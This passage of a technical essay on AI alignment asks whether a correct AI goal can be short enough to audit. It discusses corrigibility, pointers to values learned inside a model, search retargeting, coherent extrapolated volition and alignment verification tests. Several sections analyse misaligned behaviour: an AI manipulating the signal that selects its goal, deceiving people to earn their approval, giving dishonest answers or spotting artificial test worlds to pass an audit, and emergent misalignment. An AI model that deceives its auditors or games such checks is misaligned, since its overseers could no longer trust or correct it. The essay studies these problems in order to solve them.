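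His opponent replies that a cautious AI could make a burrito safely without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. He also says that even with accurate prediction, a powerful search might find a proposal that the user would approve by mistake and that would kill them. Predicted approval is therefore too weak a definition of what someone means. Approval with full understanding is better, but nobody has a short definition of full understanding.

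### Accepting correction

A corrigible AI lets people correct it, modify it and shut it down. Most goals give an AI a reason to resist, because it will achieve less of what it wants if someone changes its goal or switches it off. In *0. CAST* (2024), Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that one simple property generates obedience, transparency, low impact and willingness to be shut down. He thinks this property should be an AI's only ultimate goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes the goal as empowering designated people "to guide, correct, and control" the AI.

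One of Harms's examples shows how much of human values a corrigible AI can leave out. Alice is sad, and she likes to cheer herself up with ice cream. She sends her AI to buy groceries, which cost less than expected. An AI that shared her values might spend the change on ice cream, but a corrigible AI brings it back with the groceries.

However, the short description relies on some difficult terms. The AI has to identify the people it answers to, and it must not manipulate them, which Harms considers the hard part. Anything a very capable AI tells people may change what they ask for next, so it needs to distinguish informing them from manipulating them. That distinction depends partly on which kinds of influence people consider fair.

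Harms also proposed a mathematical measure of corrigibility, which he later said had "failed catastrophically". In simplified form, it compares two cases involving a person with randomly chosen values. In the first, the person's orders express a different set of randomly chosen values, v. In the second, they express the person's real values. The AI's score is how good the first outcome is according to v, minus how good the second is according to v.

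Suppose there are two equally likely sets of values. An outcome that one set favours is worth 1 by that set and 0 by the other, while a ruined world is worth −100 by both. An AI that always obeys has an average score of 0.5. An AI that obeys only when orders conflict with the person's real values, and otherwise ruins the world, has an average score of 50.5, because the formula counts the ruined world only where it subtracts its value, and subtracting −100 raises the score. Since people's orders usually express their values, the second AI would nearly always ruin the world.

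Harms noticed this more than a year after he published the formula, and he says that none of the researchers who read his work seem to have noticed it earlier. The formula was one line long and its readers were specialists looking at it in good faith, so their oversight weakens the hope that a short goal will be easy to audit.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses five scores instead of one principle. In the basic version, an assistant can act immediately, which disables its off switch, or wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Its goal is

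U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

U₁ is +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative. U₂ is a penalty for changing whether the off switch works. U₃ is +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise. U₄ is a penalty of up to 1 for side effects, and U₅ is the task reward, which lies between −B and B.

The weights put safety first. Suppose B is 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting instead of acting gains 20 points on the first term and loses none on the off-switch term. Acting can gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points on truthfulness, side effects and the task combined, so the assistant waits, whatever the task is. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights it also tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps.

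This goal fits on a page, but an auditor would also have to check its separate terms, which Nayebi expects developers to train on data. The proofs don't specify which side effects U₄ should measure. Nayebi also proves a version that allows for errors in the learned terms, in which the chance of a safety failure grows in proportion to the error. The theorem uses the largest error in any possible situation, so a low average error isn't enough.

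The extension to many rounds has a more serious limitation, which is that it assumes three safety margins are all larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and M is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by B. One of those margins can't exceed α₄, which is less than a quarter of M, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. A reward one round away would then be worth less than a ninth of the same reward now. An assistant that plans ahead for hours or days would not meet this condition.

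Nayebi also shows that a corrigible assistant need not be beneficial. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi adds the assumption that a person switches the assistant off whenever its action would be worse than stopping. That person has to supply the judgement that the goal leaves out. Corrigibility as a sole goal was also untested in practice when Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, with essentially no benchmarks or training runs based on the idea.

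### How much shorter, and at what cost

The written part of a limited goal could be a page or two long. Dearnaley's low estimate for a description of human values, which also used a modest standard, was about 33,000 pages. The limited goal is so much shorter because it assumes that the AI has learned what "harm" means and that people are available to answer its questions. Without those, it would have to spell out much of what a description of human values would contain. Premise 3 is therefore false for a limited AI that can consult people, and only partly true for one that can't.

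An AI that relies on people is only as good as the people it obeys. Harms calls corrigible AI "extremely vulnerable to misuse", and thinks that if the people in charge asked for a biological weapon, it would check that they understood the consequences and then build the weapon if they insisted. Arbital describes a similar temptation to misuse any task-directed AI, which lasts as long as the users have the system. With a Sovereign, the temptation comes mainly while people are building it.

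Consultation is also slow. Paul points out that people would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision. They might need advice from other AIs, and getting that advice would require further human decisions. An AI that didn't have to wait for anyone would have a large advantage.

The limits may also rule out the tasks that matter most. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a weak, safe system wouldn't protect us, because someone else would soon build a dangerous one. He thinks the first powerful AI would have to do something drastic enough to prevent that. His example, which he doesn't recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. The AI's operators would have to judge far more side effects than repainting cars would have, and many would come from technology they didn't understand.

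## Whether a short goal can point at values learned elsewhere

A limited goal can fit on a page because the AI has already learned what words like "harm" mean. A goal that covers everything people value might be short for the same reason. It could point to the part of the AI's knowledge that already describes those values instead of spelling them out. Premise 3 doesn't account for this possibility, because it requires a correct goal to contain a full description of what people value.

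### How short a pointer can be

Let V be a complete description of human values and W an AI's world model. If premise 1 is true, K(V) is large. But an AI that already has W needs only enough extra information to find V there, which is K(V|W). As with the language models discussed earlier,

K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V|W) + c.

K(V) can therefore be billions of bits while K(V|W) is a few dozen. Rearranging gives K(V|W) ≥ K(V) − K(W) − c, so the pointer to V can be that short only if K(W), the complexity of the world model, is also billions of bits.

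Suppose W has a numbered list of 2²⁰ concepts (about a million), and V is one of them. Its number takes 20 bits. Real networks have no numbered list, but many of their concepts correspond to a direction, which is a particular pattern across the numbers in an activation. If an activation has 4,096 numbers and each takes one byte, a direction takes 4 kilobytes, or about one two-millionth of a model whose weights fill 8 gigabytes. If no single concept fits, the builders could combine several. A phrase made of 50 concepts from the list would take 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, plus some bits for the grammar that joins them.

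None of these pointers means anything on its own, just as the number of a string on a disk means nothing without the disk. In a separately trained network, the same 4,096 numbers would probably correspond to nothing in particular.

Whether this refutes premise 3 depends on what counts as the goal. The file that researchers saved might be only 4 kilobytes long and still be correct, which contradicts the premise as stated. But a goal is whatever inside the AI ranks outcomes, and the pointer can't rank anything without the part of W that it refers to. Within the AI, the pointer and that part of W together compute the same function as V, so they have the same Kolmogorov complexity as V even though the file is short.

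The reply also requires W to contain human values in a form that a short program can find. Beren, an online commentator on AI, thinks that language models already meet this condition. In beren's view, training on human text gives a model good concepts of human values, and later training only has to give them priority over its other concepts. A morality that no human had written about would be much harder to instil. *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* argues more generally that the closer an AI's concepts are to human ones, the less data it takes to specify a target. Whether the moral judgements of language models are good enough to serve as V is a separate question.

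### A direction for goodness

The 2026 discussion under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* was partly about what a single "goodness" direction inside a language model proves. One participant cited work on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to do something narrow and bad, such as writing bad code, also starts giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. One or a few directions often control the change. The participant thought this suggested that a model's understanding of morality occupies a very small part of the model, and therefore that values are low-dimensional.

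The reply was the comparison with elephants: the numbers in the direction have their effect only because the model already understands goodness.

The first participant largely accepted this and suggested where the concept itself might be. If someone rewrote the model's weights so that the goodness direction was one of the axes, the direction would activate one column of numbers in the next layer, which links goodness to the model's other concepts. The length of the concept would then be the total size of the weights that deal with goodness, which nobody has measured. If they made up only a thousandth of an 8-gigabyte model, they would still take up 8 megabytes, about 2,000 times the size of the direction.

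A goodness direction is therefore evidence that K(V|W) can be small, at least for a rough version of V, but it provides almost no evidence about K(V). It counts against premise 3 but does not affect premise 1.

### Giving a search a new target

After people find a concept inside an AI, they would still need to make it the AI's goal. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described how they might do this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search".

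Wentworth makes two assumptions. The first is a version of his natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different kinds of mind will summarise the world with roughly the same concepts. If so, a capable AI will have its own concept of human values, of what its user intends, or of some other suitable target. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search process, a part of the AI that can look for ways to reach whatever target it has, much as a satnav can plan a route to any address.

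People with very good interpretability tools would then take three steps:

1. Find the AI's concept of the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that its target is that concept.

If this worked, people would no longer have to hope that training had produced the intended goal. An engineer who could retarget the CoinRun agent's search, for example, would set the target to the coin. People would also know where the goal was, because they had put it there.

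Wentworth admits that the first step is probably more like writing a sentence in the AI's internal language than picking a concept from a list. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in that language than "human values". People would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when it was only partly formed, to keep a misaligned AI from emerging first. They would still have to choose the right target. He doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

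In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the idea an interesting baseline but prefers more complicated schemes because they don't assume that the AI contains a search anyone can retarget, and because they can use weaker tools. In a debate between two AIs, for example, one might point out that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens, which could be useful to know even if nobody could find the opponent's goal.

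Shah thinks the AI systems people care about probably won't have a retargetable search, because searching is slow compared with using learned shortcuts. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might generate ten plans, or a million, and pick the best, but then most of the important work went into generating them.

Roughly speaking, picking one plan out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes 332 yes-or-no decisions, since 2³³² is about 10¹⁰⁰. Picking the best of ten takes only 3.3, and picking the best of a million takes 20. The process that generated the plans accounts for the remaining decisions. If engineers changed the target but not the generator, the AI would choose the best plan by human values from a list it had learned to produce for some other purpose.

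Wentworth replies that a good search also uses shortcuts, many of which don't depend on the target. Someone planning a route through a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a guide, whichever exit they want to reach. Another commenter is less optimistic, citing the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle pursue any aim, but its shortcuts for judging positions are about winning, and would be useless if the aim were to have as many pawns as possible. A retargeted AI might have similar trouble competing with AIs that had kept their original goals, although one reply suggests that it could still pursue human values well enough.

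Shah and Wentworth disagreed partly because they had different kinds of AI in mind. Shah had been imagining an AI that was itself one big search for a single fixed goal, while Wentworth meant one that repeatedly uses search to solve smaller problems. Wentworth would retarget only the outermost search, which sets the problems for the others. Shah found this design plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail there, but he still expected real systems to depend more on shortcuts suited to their training. *Orthogonality is expensive*, by beren, supports Shah's expectation. It points out that many agents trained by reinforcement learning have no clean division into a world model, a goal and a planner. They learn directly what to do, which makes them efficient but may make them perform badly when the reward changes.

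If Shah is right, a correct goal may still be long, but for a different reason from the one in premise 3. The AI's preferences would be spread over a huge number of learned habits, however simple or complex human values were. The original argument can't easily rely on this reason, because it assumes that researchers have already extracted the goal and saved it in a file. An AI whose goal can be separated from the rest of its network is already much like the kind Wentworth describes.

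### Pointing at a procedure

A goal can also name a way to work out values, so the AI does not need a finished concept of them. *Alignment* discusses the one-sentence goal "Do what I would have wanted you to do". A commenter there recognised it as a one-person version of coherent extrapolated volition, a much older idea.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and gave him box A would do what he said without helping him. Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts, and that choice is a simple example of his extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act where those wishes agreed.

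The idea takes a sentence or two to state. In a later paper with the same main title, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) calls it a meta-level approach, because the system would discover what goals people would want on reflection and nobody would have to program in a moral theory.

Yudkowsky's thesis about the complexity of value allows for this, because it covers only "non-meta" solutions and he counts coherent extrapolated volition as a meta one. In *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, Yudkowsky (2017) writes that all the complexity needed to specify value must in some sense be inside human brains, and asks how long a program would have to be to get an advanced AI to learn it from there. For the narrower problem of identifying a limited task from evidence about people, he sees "no strong reason" to think that the rule must be complex. So the best-known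 defender of premises 1 and 2 does not hold premise 3 in the general form the argument needs.

However, he thinks nobody has written such a program, even in rough outline. The short statement of coherent extrapolated volition hides most of the difficulty in phrases like "knew more". The 2004 paper describes the step that turns Fred's brain state into his volition as "something complicated". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says that terms like "knew more" themselves seem complicated and value-laden. It suggests that builders might first need an AI that could learn what these terms mean, and would then tell it to carry out the procedure. If so, the written goal is short only because the AI has already learned a great deal about people.

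An auditor can also judge a procedure instead of the answer it produces. Arbital compares two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. Both could accept a computer that used that method, even though neither would accept one with the other's answer built in. People who disagree about values might likewise agree on a way to settle the matter. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because scientists have often seen experiments succeed, but nobody has seen humanity's wishes extrapolated.

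Checking the output has problems too. In an Arbital example, ancient Greeks build such an AI, look at the future it has planned, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they overrule it, they may reject a correct answer because of their own mistake, but if they refuse to look, a bug in the procedure could destroy their world. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain someone's extrapolated wishes to their present self. The person would readily agree with the result at a short distance, but at a long distance neither they nor an auditor would understand it. He suggests that an AI should need much stronger grounds to do something incomprehensible based on those wishes than to refrain from something because of them.

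### Learning values from evidence

An AI could instead start out uncertain about human values and learn them as it goes. The rule for learning might be short, but an obvious version of it fails. Suppose the AI must maximise a function U₁ if people later press button 1, and another function U₂ if they press button 2. It could score 100 on U₁ but only 10 on U₂, and people are about to press button 2. The AI would then press button 1 itself, to score 100 instead of 10. Yudkowsky uses this kind of rule to show why a goal can't simply defer to a signal from people.

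A better rule treats the signal as evidence about something that is already true. The AI considers several candidates for human values, V₁, V₂ and so on, and gives each possible action the score

Σᵢ P(Vᵢ | evidence) × E[Vᵢ(outcome of the action)].

Suppose two candidates, V₁ and V₂, are equally likely to be right, and the AI must choose between two plans. Plan A is worth 10 under V₁ and 0 under V₂, and plan B is the other way round. If the AI acts immediately, it can expect a score of 5. If it asks people first and they answer correctly, it can expect 10. Forging the answer would be pointless, because the AI would know it was forged and would still be unsure which candidate was right.

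This formula fits on one line, but it relies on the AI knowing how evidence about people bears on their values. An AI that assumes people do what they value most will take every cigarette smoked by someone who wants to quit as evidence that the smoker cares more about smoking than health. More evidence of this kind makes the AI more confident in its mistake. If each cigarette favours the mistaken conclusion by two to one, ten favour it by about a thousand to one.

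Roger Dearnaley is optimistic that an AI of this type would correct itself. In the comments on *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), he says that a value learner converges on full alignment "by construction". It starts with the aim of acting in line with human values, the knowledge that it doesn't fully understand them, and some initial beliefs about what they are. He expects learning to improve those beliefs as long as they are not hopelessly wrong, and he thinks a language model would provide a very detailed initial set. The aim and the knowledge can be stated in a couple of sentences, so nearly all the length is in the initial beliefs.

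If he is right, the initial description can contain errors, which also weakens premise 2. He compares the range of acceptable starting points to a basin, where water runs to the bottom from wherever it starts. An AI in the basin must be willing to change whatever it uses to rank outcomes, and it must care what people want when it does so. Its changes must also, on balance, bring it closer to their values without taking it out of the basin on the way. The AI can't use its current goal to decide whether to adopt a new one, because each goal always scores best by its own standard. It has to judge on other evidence which goal is closer to what people want.

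That evidence is limited because behaviour alone doesn't show which goal produced it. The smoker's case is worse because the AI has ruled out the correct explanation in advance. Convergence therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the initial beliefs.

Dearnaley also makes the bolder claim that a sufficiently capable, nearly aligned AI would adopt value learning even if nobody had built it in. It would reason that people made it for a purpose, that they had probably made mistakes, and that it should correct those mistakes. A commenter objects that this confuses people's purpose in making the AI with the AI's own purpose. An AI could understand that its makers had intended a different goal and not care. Dearnaley accepts that an AI as self-interested as an evolved animal probably wouldn't be persuaded, and warns that models may pick up self-interest from human text. He expects the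 basin, the range of starting points from which an AI would correct itself, to be reasonably large. But nobody knows its size, and an auditor would need to know that the AI was in it.

### Whether the pointer picks out the right thing

If a goal points to human values instead of describing them, an auditor doesn't have to read a full description of those values, but does have to find out what the pointer refers to. This is much less work in the best case, where each yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining concepts and twenty questions are enough to pick out one concept from 2²⁰.

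The last few questions would be the hard ones, because they have to separate concepts that agree almost everywhere. An AI that has read a lot of human text will probably have separate concepts of what is good and what people call good. If the goal points to the second, the AI could succeed by deceiving people about the results.

Some cases distinguish the concept of what is good from the concept of what people call good. An auditor could describe a drug that everyone praises but that secretly causes strokes, and check whether the concept being audited still applies to it. This test relies on the auditor knowing a fact that the people in the story don't, so it wouldn't help if everyone, including the auditor, were wrong about what matters. A Greek auditor who believed in glorious death would reject the correct concept and approve the concept of what Greeks called good.

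Even a pointer that passes every test might stop referring to the right thing as the AI learns more, which is called the pointer resolution problem. Alignment researchers have illustrated it with an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. A literal answer would not help, because the altruist's real concern is closer to whether animals can suffer or have moral status. "Soul" was a vague pointer to that concern, and someone who understands the world better has to decide what it should now refer to.

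An AI's concepts may be vague in the same way, because training makes them only as precise as its tasks require. Suppose an AI has the goal of protecting people and learned its concept of a person entirely from ordinary human beings. It then discovers how to copy a human mind onto a computer. Its concept of a person might change to cover only living bodies, or to include the copies too. The AI could have behaved perfectly until then, and no test with ordinary human beings would have shown which change would happen.

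This is a serious problem for an audit, but it doesn't make premise 3 true. One bit specifies whether copies are people. Thirty such questions have about a billion possible combinations of answers, but 30 bits are enough to specify the right one, so the goal stays short. However, the auditor can't provide those bits in advance without knowing what the questions will be.

One remedy is to keep adjusting the pointer as the AI learns, as Wentworth suggests doing during training. Another is to make the target part of the training itself, so that the AI's concept of it becomes more precise as its other abilities improve. But the training signal then has to specify the target well, and people who could already do that would have less need of a pointer. A procedure such as coherent extrapolated volition seems to have an advantage, because under it the status of the copies becomes one more question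 about what people would want. The result still depends on whose wishes count, and the copies may have wishes of their own.

Premise 3 is false for an AI that has learned human values and has a goal people can set separately. A weaker claim still holds: the goal and whatever it refers to must together contain a description of about that length. To reach its conclusion, the argument would then need to extend premise 4 to the reference, by showing that people can't gain justified confidence in what a pointer refers to unless they understand all of it.

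### Whether a short goal would be a bad sign

If the original argument is right that every correct goal is too long to read, then, oddly, researchers who find a short, readable goal in an AI should conclude that the AI is misaligned. Arbital similarly calls any simple goal that is supposedly all we need to program into an AI "almost certainly wrong".

The corollary is reasonable for a short, self-contained goal. Suppose an auditor gives a goal a 50% chance of being correct, then finds that it is short and self-contained. If one correct goal in a thousand is like that, compared with one wrong goal in five, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But suppose the goal is a short pointer to values learned elsewhere, and that half of correct goals are short pointers, compared with 60% of wrong ones. Then the chance falls only to about 45%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an auditor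 should find out whether a goal refers to something else before drawing any conclusion from its length. The corollary also doesn't apply to a limited AI that people can correct.

A pointer's length doesn't indicate whether it is a good one. A goal of pleasing the grader, like the one Højmark and colleagues tested for, is also a pointer. Specifying either "what the grader wants" or "what is good for people" on the list of 2²⁰ concepts takes 20 bits. Greater length isn't evidence of a good goal either, because most long goals have nothing to do with human values.

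However, a short goal in plain words can give people false confidence. Suppose the file contains "be kind to everyone". A human reader fills in what kindness involves without noticing. The AI fills it in from its own world model, which may associate the same word with a different concept. Yudkowsky made this objection in 2004 to people who wanted to give an AI a list of moral commandments. They imagined how a thoughtful human student would respond to the list, and forgot that it makes sense only to someone who already has human psychology.

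Yudkowsky also gives the best reason for wanting a short goal. He argues that if an AI learns its own rule for identifying values, people need a stable and extremely compact version that they can understand. Otherwise it isn't clear how they could be confident that good behaviour during development would continue afterwards. A rule such as "something good happened if the humans smiled" might do well on a small scale and then fail terribly. Someone who could read the rule would see the problem at once, but might miss it if they only watched the AI make people smile.

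## Checking a goal by comparing it with a model of human values

Premise 4 is that auditing a goal means understanding its description. But an auditor who compares the goal extracted from an AI (U) with a model of human values (V) doesn't have to understand either one, so both could be far too long to read.

### How little information a comparison takes

Suppose two people in different cities each hold a file of 8 billion bytes and want to know whether the files are identical. A method that never makes a mistake must, in the worst case, transmit as many bits as one file contains, which is 64 billion.

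Two people can check whether their files are identical by sending very few bits, if they accept a tiny chance of error. They agree on a random selection of positions in the file, and each works out whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even. If the files are identical, the two answers always match. If the files differ anywhere, the answers differ half the time. After thirty rounds with fresh selections, the chance that two different files have matched every time is only about one in a billion, and each person has sent at most 30 bits without learning what the other's file contains.

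Two goals can be equally good without being identical, but this method would reject a goal that differed by one harmless bit. An auditor would rather know how often U and V rank two outcomes differently, and can estimate that from a random sample of pairs of outcomes.

### What a clean sample proves

The auditor draws pairs of outcomes at random, runs both programs on each pair, and checks whether they favour the same outcome. If U and V disagree on a fraction p of all pairs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent draws is

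(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the goal and the model disagreed on 0.1% of pairs, a sample of 3,000 pairs would contain no disagreements just under 5% of the time. Finding none in a sample of that size therefore puts the disagreement rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after n pairs with no disagreements is about 3/n, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many pairs.

| Pairs without a disagreement | Disagreement rate is below | Time for a person, at a minute a pair |
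|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 25 working years |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 25,000 working years |

The last column shows why an auditor would use a human-value model instead of asking people about every pair. A computer making a million comparisons a second would finish the last row in 50 minutes. Raising the confidence requires far fewer extra pairs than showing that the rate is lower. To be 99.9% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 6,900 pairs.

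The sample size needed doesn't depend on the length of U and V, though longer programs may take longer to run. For 3,000 pairs, each program gives 3,000 one-bit verdicts, or 375 bytes, however long it is. This comparison is a counterexample to premise 4, provided that a low disagreement rate gives auditors the kind of confidence they want.

Comparing U with V on sampled outcomes may not be enough. The result holds only for the kinds of outcome the auditor sampled, and it counts every disagreement equally. A disagreement about two almost equally good outcomes matters very little, but one about a catastrophe could destroy everything of value, and a strong optimiser may seek out such cases. The auditor therefore also needs to know how much value the disagreements could destroy.

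### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design something like a driving test, a short set of questions that people could prepare once and give to any robot. They judge a robot by its policy, which is its rule for what to do in each situation, or state. Let G*(s) be the most reward anyone could collect from state s onwards, by the human's reward function R, and let G(s) be what the robot's policy collects by the same standard. The robot is aligned to within ε if

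G*(s) − G(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

The left-hand side is the robot's regret, the value lost by not doing what would be best for the human. Exact alignment means ε is zero. Under this definition, a robot can have a reward function very different from R and still be aligned, as long as its behavior scores well enough under R.

To connect a robot's behaviour to its reward function R′, Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks an action that is best by R′. Write OPT(R) for the set of policies that are optimal for R. A rational robot is certain to be exactly aligned if R′ belongs to the aligned reward set:

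{R′ : OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)}.

A reward function belongs to the aligned reward set only if every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human. It isn't enough for one of them to be. If the robot's reward is zero everywhere, for example, all policies are optimal for it, including disastrous ones, so the set excludes that reward function.

Checking whether R′ is in the set would be laborious if the tester had to work out the robot's best policy each time. Brown and colleagues avoid this by assuming that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same k features, with weights w for the human and w′ for the robot. For each state s and action a, the tester works out Φ(s,a), the discounted total of each feature that would follow, on average, from taking a and then behaving as the human would want. Wherever a is an optimal action for the human and b is not, the robot's weights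 must satisfy

w′ · (Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0.

So the robot's weights must also rank a above b. The tester derives these inequalities once, discards the redundant ones, and can then use the rest to test any robot. A robot that satisfies them all is exactly aligned, but one that fails may still be harmless. Suppose the human likes tea and coffee equally and dislikes cola, while the robot ranks tea first, cola second and coffee last. The robot will always serve tea, but it fails the test because it ranks cola above coffee.

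In one of the test worlds, a robot crosses an island to reach a green square worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each step on land and 50 for each step in the water. A tester can verify any rational robot in this world with two questions, without learning the robot's weights. The tester asks whether the robot would rather finish at the green square than walk over more land, and whether it would rather walk over land than enter the water.

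Brown and colleagues prove that exact verification is possible with four kinds of query.

| What the robot reveals | Number of queries | How the tester uses the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 | Checks the inequalities |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k | Solves k equations for the weights |
| The total reward it expects from chosen states and actions | At most k(d + 1), where d is the most states one action can lead to | Subtracts later reward from the total to get the reward in each state, then solves for the weights |
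| Which of two courses of events it prefers | Grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required | Checks that the preferences guarantee the inequalities |

With 1,000 features, for example, the tester needs at most 1,000 reward values, however complicated each feature is. This is again far less information than a description of the goal would contain, because both sides already have the features.

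### Why watching actions is not enough

If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, no finite number of questions can verify exact alignment. The proof uses a robot that acts at random. However many questions the tester asks, this robot has some chance of answering them all correctly. If there are two possible actions, it would pass twenty questions only about once in a million attempts. But a robot that goes wrong once in 10,000 times would pass 1,000 questions about 90% of the time.

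The proof depends on the tester seeing only samples of behaviour. A tester who could see the probability of every action in every state would have no difficulty in a finite world. Developers who have an AI's network can compute those probabilities for any one input, so in practice the obstacle is the number of inputs.

Brown and colleagues also tried shortcuts that check the robot's action in a few revealing states. In random grid worlds, the most accurate shortcut was nearly perfect, though all of them can pass a misaligned robot. The tests based on weights or preferences made no mistakes in these worlds, as the theory predicts.

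Real people can't write down their reward function, so the researchers also tested a version that learns it from a person's choices and builds the questions from those choices. In a driving simulator with an artificial "human", the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions, selected from 100 recorded preferences. Accuracy fell to 72% in a small pilot that used real people's preferences.

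### Two specially built worlds

A robot that passes in one world might still fail in another where different things are possible. Without assuming shared features, Brown and colleagues prove that two specially constructed worlds can be enough to cover every world with the same states and human reward function.

The tester first rescales the human's rewards so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. In every other state, the robot chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. Suppose one state scores 0.7. In one world the gamble has a 69% chance of leading to the best state, so the human would rather stay. In the other it has a 71% chance, so the human would rather gamble. If the robot makes the same choice as the human in both worlds, its own reward for that state, rescaled the same way, must be between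 0.69 and 0.71.

If the robot passes in every state, its rewards are within 0.01 of the human's everywhere. A general bound then limits its regret. If two reward functions differ by at most δ in every state, the regret is at most

2δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 2 points out of a possible 100. The proof overlooks one case. A robot that is indifferent between all states could give the right answers by luck and behave in any way at all afterwards.

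Other researchers had shown that a tester can learn a robot's whole reward function in this way with a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. Checking the reward function against a known standard takes two queries, however many states there are. This does reduce the number of queries, but each one asks for a complete policy, so in a world with a million states the robot's two answers contain about two million choices.

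### Where a superhuman AI would break the assumptions

Rationality is perhaps the easiest assumption to accept for a superhuman AI, since a very capable system may come close to maximising something. But an AI could instead act on many learned habits that no single reward function describes.

A bigger problem is that the AI might not answer honestly. In the proofs, a robot's answers have no effect on what happens to it, but a superhuman AI that wanted people to release it would have a reason to give whatever answers would pass. The two-world test also requires the AI to behave as if the constructed worlds were real, and a very capable AI might notice that they weren't. Researchers who had the AI's goal in a file could avoid both problems by computing the answers from the file.

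The file would not solve the problem of shared features. Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption, and defend it by saying that features can be arbitrarily complex and can include ones a neural network has learned. They add that robots can already detect when their features fail to explain what a person wants, and then ask for new ones. But a superhuman AI may use concepts that people don't have, and then nobody could supply a matching human concept or say how much weight the AI's concept deserves.

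To write the inequalities, the tester must also know the human's best policy in every state, which is easy on a small island. But people would want a superhuman AI largely for tasks where they don't know the best policy, and they couldn't write the test for those tasks.

### Distances between goals

An alternative is to measure the distance between two goals directly. The obvious method, subtracting one goal's scores from the other's and combining the differences, can be badly misleading. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance even though the agent's preferences stay the same. A reward function with tiny values is very close to its own negative, even though the two rank everything in opposite orders.

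A choice among three outcomes shows how to correct this. The table compares the scores (0, 1, 2) with two alternatives. Centring subtracts the average from each score, and scaling then divides each result by the square root of the sum of the squared results.

| Scores | After centring | After scaling | Raw distance from (0, 1, 2) | Corrected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
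| 5, 7, 9 | −2, 0, 2 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1, −2 | 0.33, 1.33, −1.67 | 0.15, 0.62, −0.77 | 4.0 | 0.91 |

The corrected distance is half the raw distance between the scaled lists, so it runs from 0 to 1. After the correction, (5, 7, 9) is the same goal as (0, 1, 2) in different units, while (0, 1, −2) is close to the exact opposite of (0, 1, 2). Raw distance makes (0, 1, −2) look like the better match because two of its three numbers are the same as in (0, 1, 2).

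On this scale, 0 means the same preferences and 1 means opposite ones. Skalse and Abate (2024) say in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that unrelated goals are about 0.5 apart, but their formula gives about 0.71. The value 0.5 is the distance from any goal to complete indifference.

An AI with the goal (0, 1, −2) would pick the middle outcome, which is worth half as much as the best one by the true scores. If the middle outcome became unavailable, the AI would choose the worst outcome over the best. The distance of 0.91 is larger than the first choice alone would suggest because it reflects what could go wrong with any set of options, including options the AI doesn't currently have.

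### EPIC

Goals that cover many steps can differ in another harmless way. Suppose a walker earns a point for every metre climbed and loses one for every metre descended. These points don't change which of two routes between the same places is better, because the total depends only on the heights at the start and the end. Adding rewards of this kind is called potential shaping. If each state has a height h, the added reward for going from s to s′ is

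γh(s′) − h(s).

In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the final height's contribution to zero, so the total shaping reward depends only on where the agent starts, which its choices can't affect. Two reward functions that differ only by shaping therefore always lead to the same best behaviour, even if they look completely different.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that removes shaping before comparing. It replaces each reward R(s,a,s′) with

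R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

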